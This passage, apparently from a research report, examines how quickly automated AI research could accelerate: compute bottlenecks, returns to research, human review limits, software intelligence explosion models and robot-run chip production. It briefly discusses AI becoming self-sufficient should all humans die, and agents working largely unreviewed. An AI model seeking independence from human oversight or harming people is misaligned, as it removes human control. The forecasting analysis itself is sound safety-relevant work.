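Ho and Whitfill also criticise more broadly the evidence on whether automated research could keep accelerating. Data on AI companies leave out ideas from universities, and data on a single field leave out ideas from other fields, such as the computer vision technique that language models now depend on. The standard model of research was designed for economies whose inputs and productivity grow by a few per cent a year, while automation could increase research labour by orders of magnitude within a few years. Ho and Whitfill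 recommend giving researchers randomly chosen compute budgets to see how much each group discovers.

No better data were available by September 2026. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, list only Whitfill and Wu's estimate and call it inconclusive, although both are co-authors of the paper. They suggest experiments that randomly vary how much labour and computing power each team gets, perhaps using AI agents as the labour to save money. An even cheaper option is to ask research managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both.

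The survey couldn't settle the question because doubling labour is too small a change. With *a* at 0.5, doubling labour would make research 1.40 times as fast if ρ is −0.2 and 1.41 times as fast if ρ is 0. Managers couldn't distinguish between these speed-ups, even though a ρ of −0.2 limits the maximum speed-up to 32 times and a ρ of 0 sets no limit. A hundredfold increase in AI labour would be much more informative, since the same two values of ρ predict speed-ups of 6 and 10 times.

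Cunningham and colleagues cite OpenAI's report from July 2026 that the share of its research compute used to run coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months. This growth shows that OpenAI finds the extra labour useful, though the share must have started at 1% or less. The agents also take up chips that the company can't use for experiments at the same time.

### Getting more from each chip

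Good researchers can do more research with the same chips by testing ideas on smaller models, skipping experiments they predict aren't worth running, stopping hopeless ones early and writing more efficient code. The ceiling doesn't account for this, because it is based on the assumption that a given number of chips always supports the same amount of experimentation.

In the formula, the ceiling is proportional to K, so if AI researchers learned ten times as much from each hour of chip time, a ceiling of 5.7 would become 57. On the small problems in TasteVal, the best model already needed less than half as much chip time as the experts.

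The benefit of running smaller experiments depends on whether they predict what will work in a large model. If researchers could learn what they need from experiments a thousandth of the size, they could run a thousand times as many with the same compute. But human researchers already learn some of what they need this way, so AI would have to do it better than they do to raise the limit on the speed-up above what the present pace implies.

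In *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, Josephson (2025) found that the algorithms that help large models most also take the most compute to discover and test. Cunningham and colleagues cite evidence that pretraining methods improve by a factor of about 2.5 a year for frontier models but only 1.5 for small ones. Researchers with only enough compute for small experiments might therefore miss many of the most valuable ideas.

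Some ideas may also be useless without larger training runs. Cunningham and colleagues illustrate this with an extreme case in which a model's capability is min(A, T) × T, where A is the quality of the algorithms and T is training compute. If T is 100, raising A from 50 to 100 doubles capability, but raising it further does nothing. In this case, a company with a fixed stock of chips could soon stop making progress even with a million excellent researchers.

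Forethought replies that the largest training runs have grown faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments the world can run has fallen over the past decade. If such experiments were a strict bottleneck, algorithmic progress should have slowed, but it hasn't. This is a strong argument against an elasticity of zero, but weaker evidence about individual companies, because final training runs used only about a tenth of OpenAI's R&D compute in 2024, leaving enough for many large experiments.

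Forethought also thinks a ceiling below 10 is implausible and one below 30 somewhat implausible, so ρ is probably between −0.2 and 0. It bases this partly on conversations with AI researchers. In a survey it cites, the median guess of eight researchers was that AI progress would be six times as fast if every researcher were as good as the company's best. That is already slightly above the ceiling implied by the manufacturing estimate. But eight guesses are weak evidence, and better researchers may get more out of each chip, whereas adding researchers of the same quality wouldn't have that effect.

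METR's findings at Anthropic are better evidence against the lowest ceilings. By the earlier parity calculation, METR's central estimate implies that AI has made Anthropic's methods improve about 2.1 times as fast, which even unlimited labour couldn't achieve with ρ = −1 and equal weights. But the evidence isn't decisive, because the lower end of METR's range implies a factor of only about 1.4.

Scarce computing power probably won't stop AI from making research several times faster, but it could easily prevent a hundredfold speed-up. Even with an elasticity of substitution of 1 between labour and computing power, a thousandfold increase in labour doesn't make research a hundred times faster. A company could go that fast only if labour could truly substitute for chips, or if its AI learned far more from each experiment than people do.

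### Tasks that only people can do

So far, L has stood for labour that can do every part of a researcher's job. If AI can do only some parts, L has a limit too.

*Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* derives that limit. Suppose AI can do a share *s* of research tasks, and people concentrate on the rest. Even with unlimited AI, research labour can grow at most by a factor of

(1/(1 − s))^(1/(1 − σ))

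where σ is the elasticity of substitution between tasks, and is below 1. If σ is 0, this is the limit in Amdahl's law, so automating 90% of tasks allows at most a tenfold increase. If σ is 0.5, automating half the tasks allows a fourfold increase and automating 90% allows a hundredfold one. Doing more of the automated tasks can then partly make up for doing less of the others.

Remaining human tasks and scarce chips together limit the speed-up more than either would alone. A hundredfold increase in labour makes research 10 times as fast if ρ is 0, but only 3.9 times as fast if ρ is −0.4. The calculation assumes that people can move freely to the remaining tasks. If a company automated all its coding, its programmers wouldn't necessarily be good at choosing experiments.

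*Artificial Intelligence in Research and Development* (Jones, 2025) presents a similar model, in which a small improvement in machines at the tasks they already do speeds up research in proportion to the machines' share of spending. If machines account for 30% of the budget, making them 1% more productive speeds up research by about 0.3%. The gain shrinks as the machines improve unless they also take over new tasks, so an AI company that only kept making its coding agents faster at their existing tasks would eventually gain almost nothing.

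### What the rise in code implies

AI has changed coding more than any other part of research, so changes in coding help show how much the remaining work holds researchers back. Kwa used the same two-input formula to interpret the eightfold rise in code at Anthropic, with coding and everything else as the inputs.

Kwa estimates that a researcher's total output rose about 2.8 times, which is the square root of 8. This calculation is correct if coding used to take half of a researcher's time, AI helps with nothing else, and the elasticity of substitution between coding and other work is 1.

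This answer hardly depends on the elasticity, because researchers change how they spend their time:

| Elasticity | Coding speed-up needed for 8× code | Time spent coding afterwards | Rise in total output |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 23× | 17% | 2.7× |
| 1 | 8× | 50% | 2.8× |
| 2 | 4.8× | 83% | 2.9× |

If coding and other work are complements, researchers spend the time they save on whatever else limits their progress. For them to produce eight times as much code, AI must then have made coding 23 times faster. If the two are substitutes, researchers spend most of the day coding, so a smaller speed-up is enough to produce the same amount of code.

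The close agreement is partly luck, because the same elasticities would give between 3.4 and 6 times the output for a 20-fold rise in code.

Kwa thinks a coding speed-up of more than 23 times is implausible, which would put the elasticity above 0.5. That would be evidence that the rest of a researcher's job isn't a strict bottleneck on the value of more code. But this elasticity is between two kinds of work by the same person, so it can't show whether labour can replace chips.

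The estimate is much more sensitive to the share of their time researchers used to spend coding. If that share was 30% instead of half, and the elasticity is 1, total output has risen only 1.9 times. The estimate would also be too high if AI writes wordier or less useful code, or if researchers now spend more time coding than is best for their research.

Nate Rush, a colleague at METR, agreed that researchers' output could have doubled but thought Kwa had inferred too much from a single metric. If AI uses 1.5 times as many lines to do the same job, and half of the code left after adjusting for that is nearly worthless, Anthropic's engineers would be writing only about 2.7 times as much useful code. Total output would then have risen by a factor of 1.6, not 2.8. Kwa considers a factor below 2 possible but unlikely, and gives a central estimate of about 2.5.

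Even if Kwa is right, we can infer little from the result about the ceiling that scarce chips impose. With equal weights, 2.8 times as much research labour makes research 1.5 times as fast if ρ is −1 and 1.7 times as fast if ρ is 0. These speeds are far too close to tell apart with today's data. Yet if ρ is −1, research can reach at most twice its starting pace and is already about halfway to that ceiling, while if ρ is 0 there is no ceiling.

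### Research taste

When chips are scarce, choosing the right experiments matters more than having many ideas. Suppose a company can test 20 ideas a month and one idea in a hundred works. If it tests ideas at random, it finds one that works every five months on average. A million more agents proposing equally good ideas wouldn't change that. If the company could pick ideas well enough that one in ten of those it tested worked, it would find two a month, ten times as many, with the same chips.

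Many copies of a weak researcher may not match a strong one. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* notes that standard economic models of research imply that enough first-year computer science students would do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. The paper considers this implausible. If this is right, a company whose agents have poor research taste can't make up for it by running more of them.

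Some evidence suggests that AI can already help with these choices. *Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) cites an experiment in which AI systems predicted which of two research ideas would score better on benchmarks, sometimes more accurately than human experts. Picking the better of two written ideas is easier than finding a promising direction nobody has considered, but it is close to what a company would need to do to sort through a million agents' proposals.

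Taste will probably limit progress for less time than chips will. Data centres take time to build, but once a company has trained a model with better judgement, it can use that model for all its agents immediately. Until then, people with good taste could remain valuable even if AI did nearly everything else, because each of their choices would affect how a large number of chips were used.

### Training runs and other waits

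Some research steps have to happen one after another. If each of ten experiments takes a week and depends on the result of the one before, the series takes ten weeks, however many agents are available. Ho and Whitfill point out that even infinitely many copies of Radford couldn't make infinite progress in five minutes. The two-input formula leaves out this limit, so when ρ is zero or above, it allows research to go arbitrarily fast given enough labour.

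The longest wait is usually for a large training run, which Chan and colleagues say can take three months or more. Suppose a company takes six months to develop each new model, including three for the training run. If AI did everything else instantly, the company could produce new models only twice as often. Each model might be a bigger improvement, since AI agents would have three months to prepare it, but they couldn't learn from the finished model until its training run ended.

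Companies can shorten the wait by training an existing model further instead of starting again. Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* argues that more efficient methods also let a model reach a given level of capability sooner. If a new method halves the computation, a 90-day run takes 45 days on the same chips. To save that time, the company would have to accept a model no better than the one it had planned, when it could use the full 90 days to train a stronger one.

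Chan and colleagues found no direct evidence on how much these waits would slow automated research. The waits seem unlikely to matter much for a speed-up of two or three times, because small experiments can finish quickly and many can run at once. At ten times today's pace, a company would make a year of today's progress in about five weeks, which is less time than one long training run takes. It would therefore have to get most of its gains without training large models from scratch.

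### Human review

People may also have to check what the agents do. Suppose a company's agents produce 50,000 results a day and its reviewers can examine 500. The company can either require a person to approve every result before anyone uses it, which limits research to the reviewers' pace, or leave 99% of the results unchecked.

Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe how automation could affect both the need for review and people's ability to do it. Agents produce more code, experiments and decisions than people can, and faster progress raises the stakes of each decision. Researchers who no longer do the work themselves may lose the detailed knowledge they need to spot mistakes. But automation also gives them more time for checking, and agents leave much fuller records of their work than people do. AI tools could also do some of the reviewing. Companies could track how researchers divide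 their time and how many errors they miss to find out which effect is stronger.

The limit set by human review is partly a choice, unlike a shortage of chips. A company in a race could review less, and its research would speed up at first. But agents that build on a false result waste chip time as well as their own work, so a company that stopped checking too early could end up progressing more slowly.

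## Whether automated research would keep accelerating

A company that automated its research might reach five times its present pace and stay there, or it might go on to ten times and then fifty because each improvement in its AI made the next one come sooner. Forecasters call the second possibility a software intelligence explosion, a self-sustaining acceleration of AI progress through better software alone, with the stock of chips held fixed. Software here includes algorithms, training data and the way agents organise their work.

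Chan and colleagues, including OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, and Jack Clark of Anthropic, consider such an explosion possible but call the evidence preliminary and sometimes mixed. They focus on software because a better model can be used for further research almost as soon as it exists, whereas better chips usually require years of manufacturing and construction.

### The premises of the argument

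The argument has four premises:

1. Automated researchers can improve AI software.
2. Better software gives a company more researchers, or better ones, on the same chips.
3. This gain outweighs the rising difficulty of finding new ideas.
4. No other input runs short first.

#### Automated researchers improve software

Agents already find better training methods for small models, so few people would reject the first premise outright. The main objection is that agents can do only parts of the research, and the people doing the rest would slow them down.

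Chan and colleagues reply with a 2026 theoretical paper by Tom Davidson and others, in which research can keep accelerating despite the tasks still left to humans if automation spreads fast enough through both software and hardware research. They also cite an AI system that came up with research ideas, ran the experiments and wrote a paper that passed peer review at a workshop of a leading machine-learning conference, though workshops can have laxer standards than the main conference. These replies show that acceleration could continue despite the objection, but they don't show that the objection is wrong, because nobody has data on which tasks will be hardest to automate.

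#### Better software means more or better researchers

If a new method halves the computing power needed to run a model, a company can run twice as many copies. Chan and colleagues report that the price of reaching a given level of performance has fallen 9- to 900-fold a year, depending on the level, partly because hardware got cheaper. They calculate that, at the current pace of efficiency gains, a fully automated workforce would grow a hundredfold within months or years. The number of researchers in the United States took seven decades to grow that much.

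A method that makes training more efficient instead lets the company train a more capable model, which gives it better researchers but not more of them. The objection is that nobody knows how many ordinary researchers a better one is worth. Chan and colleagues reply that this uncertainty could favour an explosion, because if many mediocre researchers can't replace a brilliant one, gains in capability are worth more than a headcount implies.

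#### The gain outweighs the rising difficulty

Researchers find the easy ideas first. In computer hardware, agriculture and drug development, it has taken more and more researchers to keep progress going at the same rate. Those who expect automated research to keep accelerating argue that an automated workforce could grow faster than the problems get harder. Most of the research on software explosions tries to estimate these two rates.

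#### Nothing else runs short

Scarce chips may limit the pace of research, but that limit could still be far above today's pace. Forethought calculates a limit of roughly 30 times today's pace for ρ = −0.2. At that speed, research could make a year of today's progress in less than two weeks.

Training data could also run short. According to Chan and colleagues, new text is appearing on the internet so slowly that after 2028 it probably won't sustain today's pace of progress, let alone a faster one. In mathematics and coding, developers already get around this by having models attempt problems and learn from the attempts that succeed. The method suits AI research too, because agents can change a model and measure whether the change helped. It is less likely to work in biology, where experiments can be slow, expensive and hard to interpret.

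### The growth model

The standard model of the third premise comes from the economics of innovation:

growth rate of S = c·L^λ·S^(−β)

S is the level of software, L is research labour and c is a constant. The exponent λ measures how much extra labour helps. If λ is 1, doubling the number of researchers doubles the rate of progress. λ is lower if researchers duplicate one another's work. The exponent β measures how much harder further progress gets as software improves.

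While people do the research, better software doesn't create more researchers, so each improvement slows the next unless the company hires. Under full automation, L rises in proportion to S, and the growth rate becomes proportional to S^(λ − β). Progress then accelerates only if λ is greater than β. Forecasters usually express this condition as a ratio, *r* = λ/β, which has to exceed 1. (It has nothing to do with the *r* in the formulas for adequacy, parity and supremacy.)

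Suppose λ is 0.6 and β is 0.5, so *r* is 1.2. When software doubles, the automated workforce doubles too, which would make research 2^0.6, or 1.52, times as fast if the problems stayed equally hard. But they get harder by a factor of 2^0.5, or 1.41, so the growth rate rises by a factor of 1.52/1.41, or 1.07. After ten doublings, the growth rate is twice what it was at the start.

If β is 0.75, then *r* is 0.8 and each doubling multiplies the growth rate by 0.90. After ten doublings, the growth rate is about a third of its initial value.

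### Estimates of r

Researchers estimate *r* from historical data. If software improved at a steady rate while research effort grew, the extra effort must have exactly offset the rising difficulty, so *r* equals the growth rate of software divided by the growth rate of effort. For example, if software doubled every 12 months and effort doubled every 15, *r* would be 1.25.

In March 2025, Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson argued for Forethought that the feedback from automated research could overcome diminishing returns. They relied on estimates of the returns to research for a few kinds of software, including image recognition, game-playing and other systems that learn by trial and error, and programs that solve logic puzzles or optimisation problems. Critics objected that these fields are much narrower than AI research as a whole, and that the data on the two machine-learning fields covered only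 ten and four years. One reply is that a narrow field should run out of ideas sooner, since there are only so many ways to improve a draughts program. If so, the returns in a broad field could be higher.

Ho and Whitfill made newer estimates for three fields, measuring research effort by the number of published papers. Their central estimates range from 1.2 to 1.9. The highest is for language models, with a 90% credible interval from 1.07 to 3.21. The intervals for image recognition and reinforcement learning extend below 1, and one reaches as low as 0.38.

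Another method uses OpenAI's spending and staff since late 2022. Software efficiency grew at a continuous rate of about 1.1 a year, compute at 1.3 and staff at 0.85. If compute gets two-thirds of the weight, research effort grew at about 1.15, which makes *r* about 0.96. This method avoids counting papers but leaves out university work, where the numbers of researchers and chips have probably grown more slowly. Including that work would lower the growth rate of research effort and raise *r*.

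#### What happens when chips stop growing

These estimates describe a period when companies were adding chips as well as people, whereas in a software explosion only labour grows. Ho and Whitfill calculate that if labour has a weight of one-third and an elasticity of substitution of 1 with compute, *r* falls to a third, which lowers their central estimates to between 0.4 and 0.63, well below the threshold of 1. Even the estimate of 1.9 would stay above the threshold only if labour had a weight above about one-half.

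Better software might keep automated research accelerating by reducing the compute each experiment needs, so that a fixed stock of chips could run more experiments. This depends on how large the experiments have to be. If researchers can learn what they need from models of a fixed quality, each gain in efficiency lets them run more experiments. If they have to experiment at close to the scale of the largest models, efficiency gains don't help, because the company uses the same gains to make its largest models better. Whitfill and Wu got opposite answers about whether research labor can substitute for compute, depending on which of these they assumed.

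The size of the experiments that researchers need could therefore matter more than the exact value of *r*.

#### Biases in both directions

Chan and colleagues list several reasons why the historical estimates of *r* could be too high or too low, and nobody knows which errors are larger. Some estimates are too high if growing compute caused part of the progress attributed to software. The Transformer, for example, improves large training runs much more than small ones, so its gains would have been much smaller if compute had not grown. Other errors make *r* look too low, because most estimates leave out improvements made after a model's initial training and better tools for agents.

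### How large and how long the acceleration could be

Chan and colleagues average Ho and Whitfill's figures for the three fields, which gives λ = 1.40 and β = 1.01. At these values, each doubling of software multiplies the growth rate by 1.31, so the next doubling takes 76% as long. If the first takes 4.5 months, research reaches ten times its initial pace after about 17 months, and a year of today's progress then takes about five weeks. The calculation does not account for any shortage of chips or data.

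A λ of 1.40 is surprisingly high, because it means that doubling the number of researchers would make research 2.6 times as fast, yet Chan and colleagues expect extra researchers to duplicate work. With the same *r* but a λ of 0.6, reaching ten times the pace would take about three years and require software to improve about a millionfold, instead of 360-fold. Software might reach its physical limits first.

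#### Forethought's projection

Davidson and Tom Houlden made a fuller projection for Forethought in August 2025. Their model starts when AI can fully automate AI research, and they ran it many times with different values for three uncertain quantities: the initial speed-up, *r*, and how far software can improve. Their median estimates were 8 for the initial speed-up and 1.2 for *r*. They thought it somewhat more likely than not that AI would make more than three years of progress in one year, and gave about a 20% chance that it would make more than ten.

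The initial speed-up matters because progress can be very fast for a while even if *r* is below 1. This table shows how many years of software progress, at today's pace, a company would make in its first 12 months of automated research. It uses the growth model with λ = 0.6 and a present doubling time of 4.5 months.

| Initial speed-up | *r* = 0.8 | *r* = 1 | *r* = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2× | 1.6 | 2 | 2.5 |
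| 3× | 2.2 | 3 | 4.4 |
| 8× | 4.2 | 8 | No finite answer |

With an initial speed-up of 8 and an *r* of 0.8, the company makes 4.2 years of progress in the first year and 1.9 in the second. By the time the acceleration fades, the AI has changed a great deal. With an *r* of 1.2, the formula gives infinite progress after about eight months, so something the formula leaves out would have to limit progress before then.

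Davidson and Houlden handle this by gradually lowering *r* as software approaches its limits. They estimated those limits by asking people how far efficiency could improve beyond that of the human brain and having others review the answers. In a discussion of *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be*, Davidson conceded that these estimates are especially speculative and that a much wider range would be fair. A wider range would make very dramatic explosions more likely. It would have less effect on the chance of making three years of progress in one year, because the limits are probably much more than three years of progress away.

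#### Retraining time

In the growth model, every improvement helps the researchers immediately. In practice, when agents discover a better training method, they don't become more capable until someone trains a new model with it. The AI Futures Project added this delay to its model in August 2026. The predicted takeoff, the period from Automated Coder to much more powerful AI, became somewhat slower, and very fast takeoffs became less likely.

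If agents benefit from new methods only once every three months, then with the λ and β that Chan and colleagues use, research takes about three years, rather than 17 months, to average ten times its initial pace. This assumption exaggerates the delay, since some improvements, such as running a model more efficiently, don't require retraining.

The project's forecasters adjust the model's results in different ways. Halstead gives a 25% chance that hidden delays will make the step from Automated Coder to Top-Expert-Dominating AI take at least six months. Lifland expects a faster takeoff than the model does, because the model leaves out the automation of hardware research and production.

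### From research parity to research supremacy

Cotra guesses that AI research will reach supremacy within about a year of parity. A simple version of the growth model shows what that would require.

Suppose human and AI labour are interchangeable, and each supplies half the total at parity. Human labour then stays constant while AI labour grows in proportion to software. Suppose also that working with people uses up 1% of the company's research labour. The company reaches supremacy when people supply less than 1% of the total, which requires AI labour to grow 99-fold, or by 6.6 doublings.

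The middle column shows how long the step takes if software is doubling every 4.5 months at parity. The last column shows how many times faster the doubling would have to be at parity for the step to take a year.

| Returns to research | Months from parity to supremacy | Speed needed for one year |
|---|---|---|
| *r* = 1.39 (λ = 1.40, β = 1.01) | 26 | 2.2× |
| *r* = 1.2 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.5) | 32 | 2.7× |
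| *r* = 1 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.6) | 41 | 3.4× |
| *r* = 0.8 (λ = 0.6, β = 0.75) | 60 | 5.0× |
| *r* = 0.4 (λ = 0.2, β = 0.5) | 72 | 6.0× |

An *r* above 1 helps but is not essential, because the company needs only a limited number of doublings. The pace at parity matters at least as much. If compute and methods contribute equally, METR's central estimate implies that Anthropic's methods are already improving about three times as fast as before October 2025. That would be enough if *r* is 1.2, and the pace will probably be higher by the time research reaches parity. But in the last row, where scarce chips cut *r* from 1.2 to 0.4, the company would need twice the current pace.

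The improvement needed from each generation of models also depends on how long retraining takes. If each generation takes six months, the company gets two in the year, and each has to multiply AI labour by about ten. If each takes three months, the company gets four, and each has to multiply AI labour by just over three.

The assumption that people and AI are interchangeable is the most doubtful. If the elasticity of substitution between them is 2, AI labour has to grow about 39,000-fold before people contribute only 1%, which takes 15 doublings instead of the 6.6 needed if they were interchangeable. Cotra herself expects people to keep an edge in many subtasks at parity. In Jones's model of research, a laboratory gives a task to a machine only if the machine gets more done per dollar than a person. Supremacy requires AI to meet that condition on practically every task, so one persistent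 weakness could delay it even if AI improved enormously at everything else.

Cotra's guess is therefore reasonable if research is already several times faster than in 2025 when AI reaches parity, and if none of AI's weaknesses lasts much longer than the others. If chips are a tight constraint or a few human skills prove hard to replace, a gap of several years is more likely.

### Whether the outside world sets the pace

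In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, a conversation with Cotra, Narayanan says he expects the world outside AI companies to limit how fast AI can develop. He argues that AI has to learn many jobs by doing real work inside real organisations. An agent that books travel, for example, has to encounter the failures that happen with real bookings. Collecting that experience takes time, and customers may not want to have it practise on them. Mistakes are also more serious in some tasks than others, since a shopping agent's mistake costs someone money, while a bad research summary wastes a few minutes.

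AI research is one of the fields where this limit should be weakest. A failed experiment uses chip time but harms no customer, and the company can run another the same day. Narayanan's argument is therefore a better reason to expect slow progress in medicine or law than in the design of training algorithms.

Cotra replied that AI companies might not need much outside experience. They could train a system on simulations and their own internal work until it learned new tasks as flexibly as a person does, then apply it elsewhere. Narayanan agreed that this kind of transfer, for example from games to open-ended tasks, would be evidence against the speed limit.

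#### Fast research and slow adoption

Narayanan also expects a long gap between what AI can do and what people use it for, with economic change spread over decades. This is compatible with a software explosion, because a company could make ten years of progress in one year while most hospitals were still using last year's model.

Chan and colleagues accept part of this argument. They note that even generally superhuman AI might not speed up technological progress much, because running experiments, obtaining specialised materials and complying with regulations all take time. In drug development, as Jones describes it, researchers have to test a compound in cells, animals and people, and better reasoning doesn't make patients respond sooner.

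Cotra thinks the average pace of adoption is the wrong thing to watch, because the first dangerous use of AI needs only one organisation willing to try it, although the last job to be automated may be in a cautious, heavily regulated profession. Cotra is most concerned that companies will use their best AI almost entirely for further AI research, so that little changes in the outside world until very capable systems arrive all at once.

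Of the 20 researchers who gave Field and colleagues a clear view, half thought companies would keep models capable of AI research to themselves, and a fifth expected a public release. The usual reasons for keeping them were that a release would help competitors and that the chips would be worth more in research. Others said that companies need revenue to satisfy investors. This need gives customers some influence over the pace of progress, but less over a software explosion, which by definition needs no new chips. The academics in the study were more sceptical of explosive growth than the researchers at leading companies, who know more about current systems but may be more invested in their success.

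#### What would change Narayanan's mind

Cotra asked Narayanan to imagine seeing inside AI companies and finding that they deferred to AI across broad areas, let it work at the level of a team leader, and trusted it with purchasing and large sums of money. Narayanan said this would be very strong evidence and would substantially change his views.

Part of that evidence now exists, since agents lead about a quarter of Anthropic's research work. But people still make the most consequential decisions, so companies haven't reached the level of deference that Cotra described. The evidence also comes from inside AI companies, where Narayanan's speed limit is weakest, so it is much more useful for judging whether research could accelerate than how soon people in other industries would notice.

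## Automating the production of chips, power and robots

An AI company could hand all its research to AI and still depend on people for chips, electricity and repairs. Cotra guesses that sustaining today's AI systems takes tens of millions of people. In Asterisk, the journalist Timothy B. Lee agreed with that guess but disagreed sharply with Cotra about how soon the number could fall to zero.

### What adequacy requires at each link

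An AI production chain without people could be slow and wasteful and still be adequate, but every link would have to work.

| Link | What machines would have to do without people |
|---|---|
| Mining | Extract quartz, copper and other minerals, and open new deposits as old ones run out |
| Materials | Purify silicon, turn it into wafers, and make the gases and chemicals that chip factories use |
| Chip-making equipment | Build and calibrate lithography machines, which print circuit patterns with light, and make their spare parts |
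| Chip factories | Carry out hundreds of processing steps in order, and work out why a batch has failed |
| Power | Keep power plants and the grid running, and replace equipment as it wears out |
| Data centres | Put up buildings, install chips, and replace faulty cables and cooling pumps |
| Repair | Fix faults at every other link, including faults that have never occurred before |
| Robots | Build and mend the machines that do all this, down to their motors and gears |

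If any link needs people, the chain falls short of adequacy, though the effects could take years to appear. Suppose data centres contain a million working chips, a tenth of them fail each year, and warehouses hold 200,000 spares. If robots can swap chips and keep the power on but can't run a chip factory, no new chips are made, but the spares keep the number of working chips at a million for two years after the people leave. Six years after that, about half are still running.

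The chance that every link will work by a given date depends on whether the links have a common solution. If each of the eight has a 90% chance and they are independent, the chance that all of them work is 43%. If one advance would solve them all, that chance is close to 90%.

Cotra expects general-purpose robots to be that advance. Language models learned coding, conversation and essay writing at about the same time by training on a broad range of text, and she thinks robots will learn physical skills in a similar way. Asterisk's interviewer, Clara Collier, pointed out that suppliers far up the supply chain may have little incentive to train AI for their own processes. General-purpose robots would matter most there, because nobody would have to develop a special machine for each supplier.

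### Parity and supremacy in production

When AI reaches parity in production depends on which machines we assume people lose along with the AI. Nobody can make a modern chip by hand, so people without any machines would produce none, and AI would reach parity as soon as it reached adequacy. The comparison is more useful if people keep ordinary machinery and lose only the AI that helps run it.

Parity is a long way past adequacy. People ran chip factories and power plants for decades with hardly any AI, and could probably keep production near its present rate without it. If they could produce 95 units for every 100 produced today, machines on their own would have to produce more than 95 to reach parity. A machine-run production chain that started at one unit and doubled its output every year would take about six and a half years to get there.

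Supremacy could come before machines are better than people at every job. Factories have walkways, safety fences and robots that slow down when someone comes near, all because people work there. If a plant could produce more without these measures, removing the people could raise output even if people were still better at a few tasks.

### Self-sufficient AI

Cotra's January 2026 milestone, self-sufficient AI, is harder to meet than production adequacy because the AI systems and their physical infrastructure would have to keep multiplying indefinitely if every human died.

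Self-sufficient AI has to grow, but adequacy allows the AI population to shrink. Starting with a million chips, if a tenth of those still working fail each year and machines make only 10,000 new ones a year, production continues, but the number of working chips falls towards 100,000.

Adequacy also supposes that only the people in AI production are gone. Others could still maintain the roads and run the ports that the AI supply chain uses. Collier doubted that anyone could separate this supply chain from the rest of the economy, but anyone forecasting adequacy has to decide which work counts as AI production. Self-sufficiency avoids this problem because it supposes that people are gone from every sector.

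A production chain would also need new science to run indefinitely. According to Planned Obsolescence, AI systems could at first multiply by making their software more efficient, so that more copies fit on the same chips. Later they would have to build more hardware, find substitutes for scarce materials and deal with pollution from their own industry, and they might have to prepare for geomagnetic storms. A chain that could only repeat today's methods might be adequate for decades, but it would not be self-sufficient, because it would stop when a mineral ran out.

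Cotra chose this milestone partly because AI that killed every human before becoming self-sufficient would also destroy itself. In January she thought AI might become self-sufficient within five years and more likely than not would within ten.

### From research supremacy to production supremacy

In April, Cotra argued that automated research would lead to automated production. AI systems developed without human researchers would probably learn new skills from orders of magnitude less data than today's systems need, including operating robots, mining, electrical engineering and making chips. Reaching adequacy, parity and supremacy in production would then mainly require deploying AI in enough places and building enough machines for it to control.

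Learning from less data would weaken the speed limit that Cotra and Narayanan discussed, in which AI has to wait for real-world failures to learn from. If a robot needs 1,000 hours of practice to learn a repair, an AI that learns 100 times as efficiently needs ten. But some faults occur only once a year on a given machine, however efficiently the AI learns. A company with 100 identical machines would see about two such faults a week and could pool the records. Chip-making uses a good deal of rare equipment, for which the wait would be longest.

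Physical work might also need much more computing power than cognitive work. *Moravec's paradox* is the observation that many tasks that are easy for people, such as handling objects, are hard for machines. *Moravec's Paradox and Restrepo's Model* (2025) builds this into a model of economic growth. In its numerical example, AI can do all cognitive work after 11.5 years and all physical work after about 92 years.

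The 80-year gap results from assuming that an hour of physical work takes ten million times as much computation as an hour of cognitive work, and that computing power grows by only 20% a year. If computing power doubled every year, the gap would be 23 years. The example also assumes 10^21 operations per hour of physical work, enough to occupy nearly 300 H100 chips and far more than today's factory robots use. The 80-year figure illustrates how a long gap could arise and isn't a forecast.

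### What factory robots can do today

Most factory robots are arms or other fixed machines that repeat a programmed movement. The International Federation of Robotics (2026) counts 5 million industrial robots in the world's factories. The world average is 152 robots for every 10,000 manufacturing employees. South Korea, the most automated country, has 1,066, which is still only about one robot for every nine employees.

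Humanoid robots are meant to do more varied work, but so far each deployment covers a narrow task. *Humanoid robots are starting real jobs* (Sellers, 2026) reports that Figure AI's robots loaded more than 90,000 sheet-metal parts over 11 months at a BMW plant. Agility Robotics' Digit has moved more than 100,000 storage boxes at a warehouse in Georgia, a small volume for a large distribution centre.

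Xinhua's *China's humanoid robots face their real test on the factory floor* (2026) describes an industrial robot that taps holes in seat-belt parts in as little as 12.9 seconds, while a worker takes about 18. The same model completed 2,283 tasks without an error during an eight-hour trial at an electronics manufacturer. So robots can already be faster and more reliable than people at a single station.

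Soft materials are harder for robots to handle. The Chinese company Aitu says its robots separate pieces of one type of fabric with a 97% success rate. At one piece every ten seconds, that is about 11 failures an hour that someone has to deal with. At 99.99%, there would be one failure every 28 hours. The Chinese news report *人形机器人进厂，效率只有人工3成？* (潮新闻, June 2026) quoted Aitu's chief executive as saying that the robots worked at 20–30% of human efficiency. The company's general manager told Xinhua that humanoids still can't run an entire production flow without people.

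None of the systems in this work comes close to being able to maintain a chip factory. Adequacy requires machines to recover from failures, though not to work at human speed, and the published success rates give little information about whether they can recover.

### Where Cotra and Lee disagree

In their 2026 conversation in Asterisk, Cotra repeated that self-sufficient AI was more likely than not within ten years. Lee put the chance at less than 10% within 20 years. His median estimate was 50 years, with a 10–20% chance that it never arrives, though he had said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the necessary cognitive abilities within ten years.

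#### Brains or bodies

Cotra thinks humanoid robots are not yet very useful mainly because the AI controlling them isn't good enough. Lee thinks their bodies are also far behind. The human hand has a great many touch sensors and can apply exactly the right force. Picking up a fragile object is harder for a robot than dancing, which looks impressive but is fairly easy.

Recent results give Cotra some support. The roboticist Benjie Holson drew up 15 household challenges, such as spreading peanut butter, and expected them to take years. According to Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots*, the company Physical Intelligence completed 11 of them within months. In *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials*, Salvador (2026) reports that Figure's robots completed 56% of trials of household tasks in 30 unfamiliar homes. A model trained without Figure's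 data on human behaviour completed 9%, so the improvement came from better training data rather than better hands.

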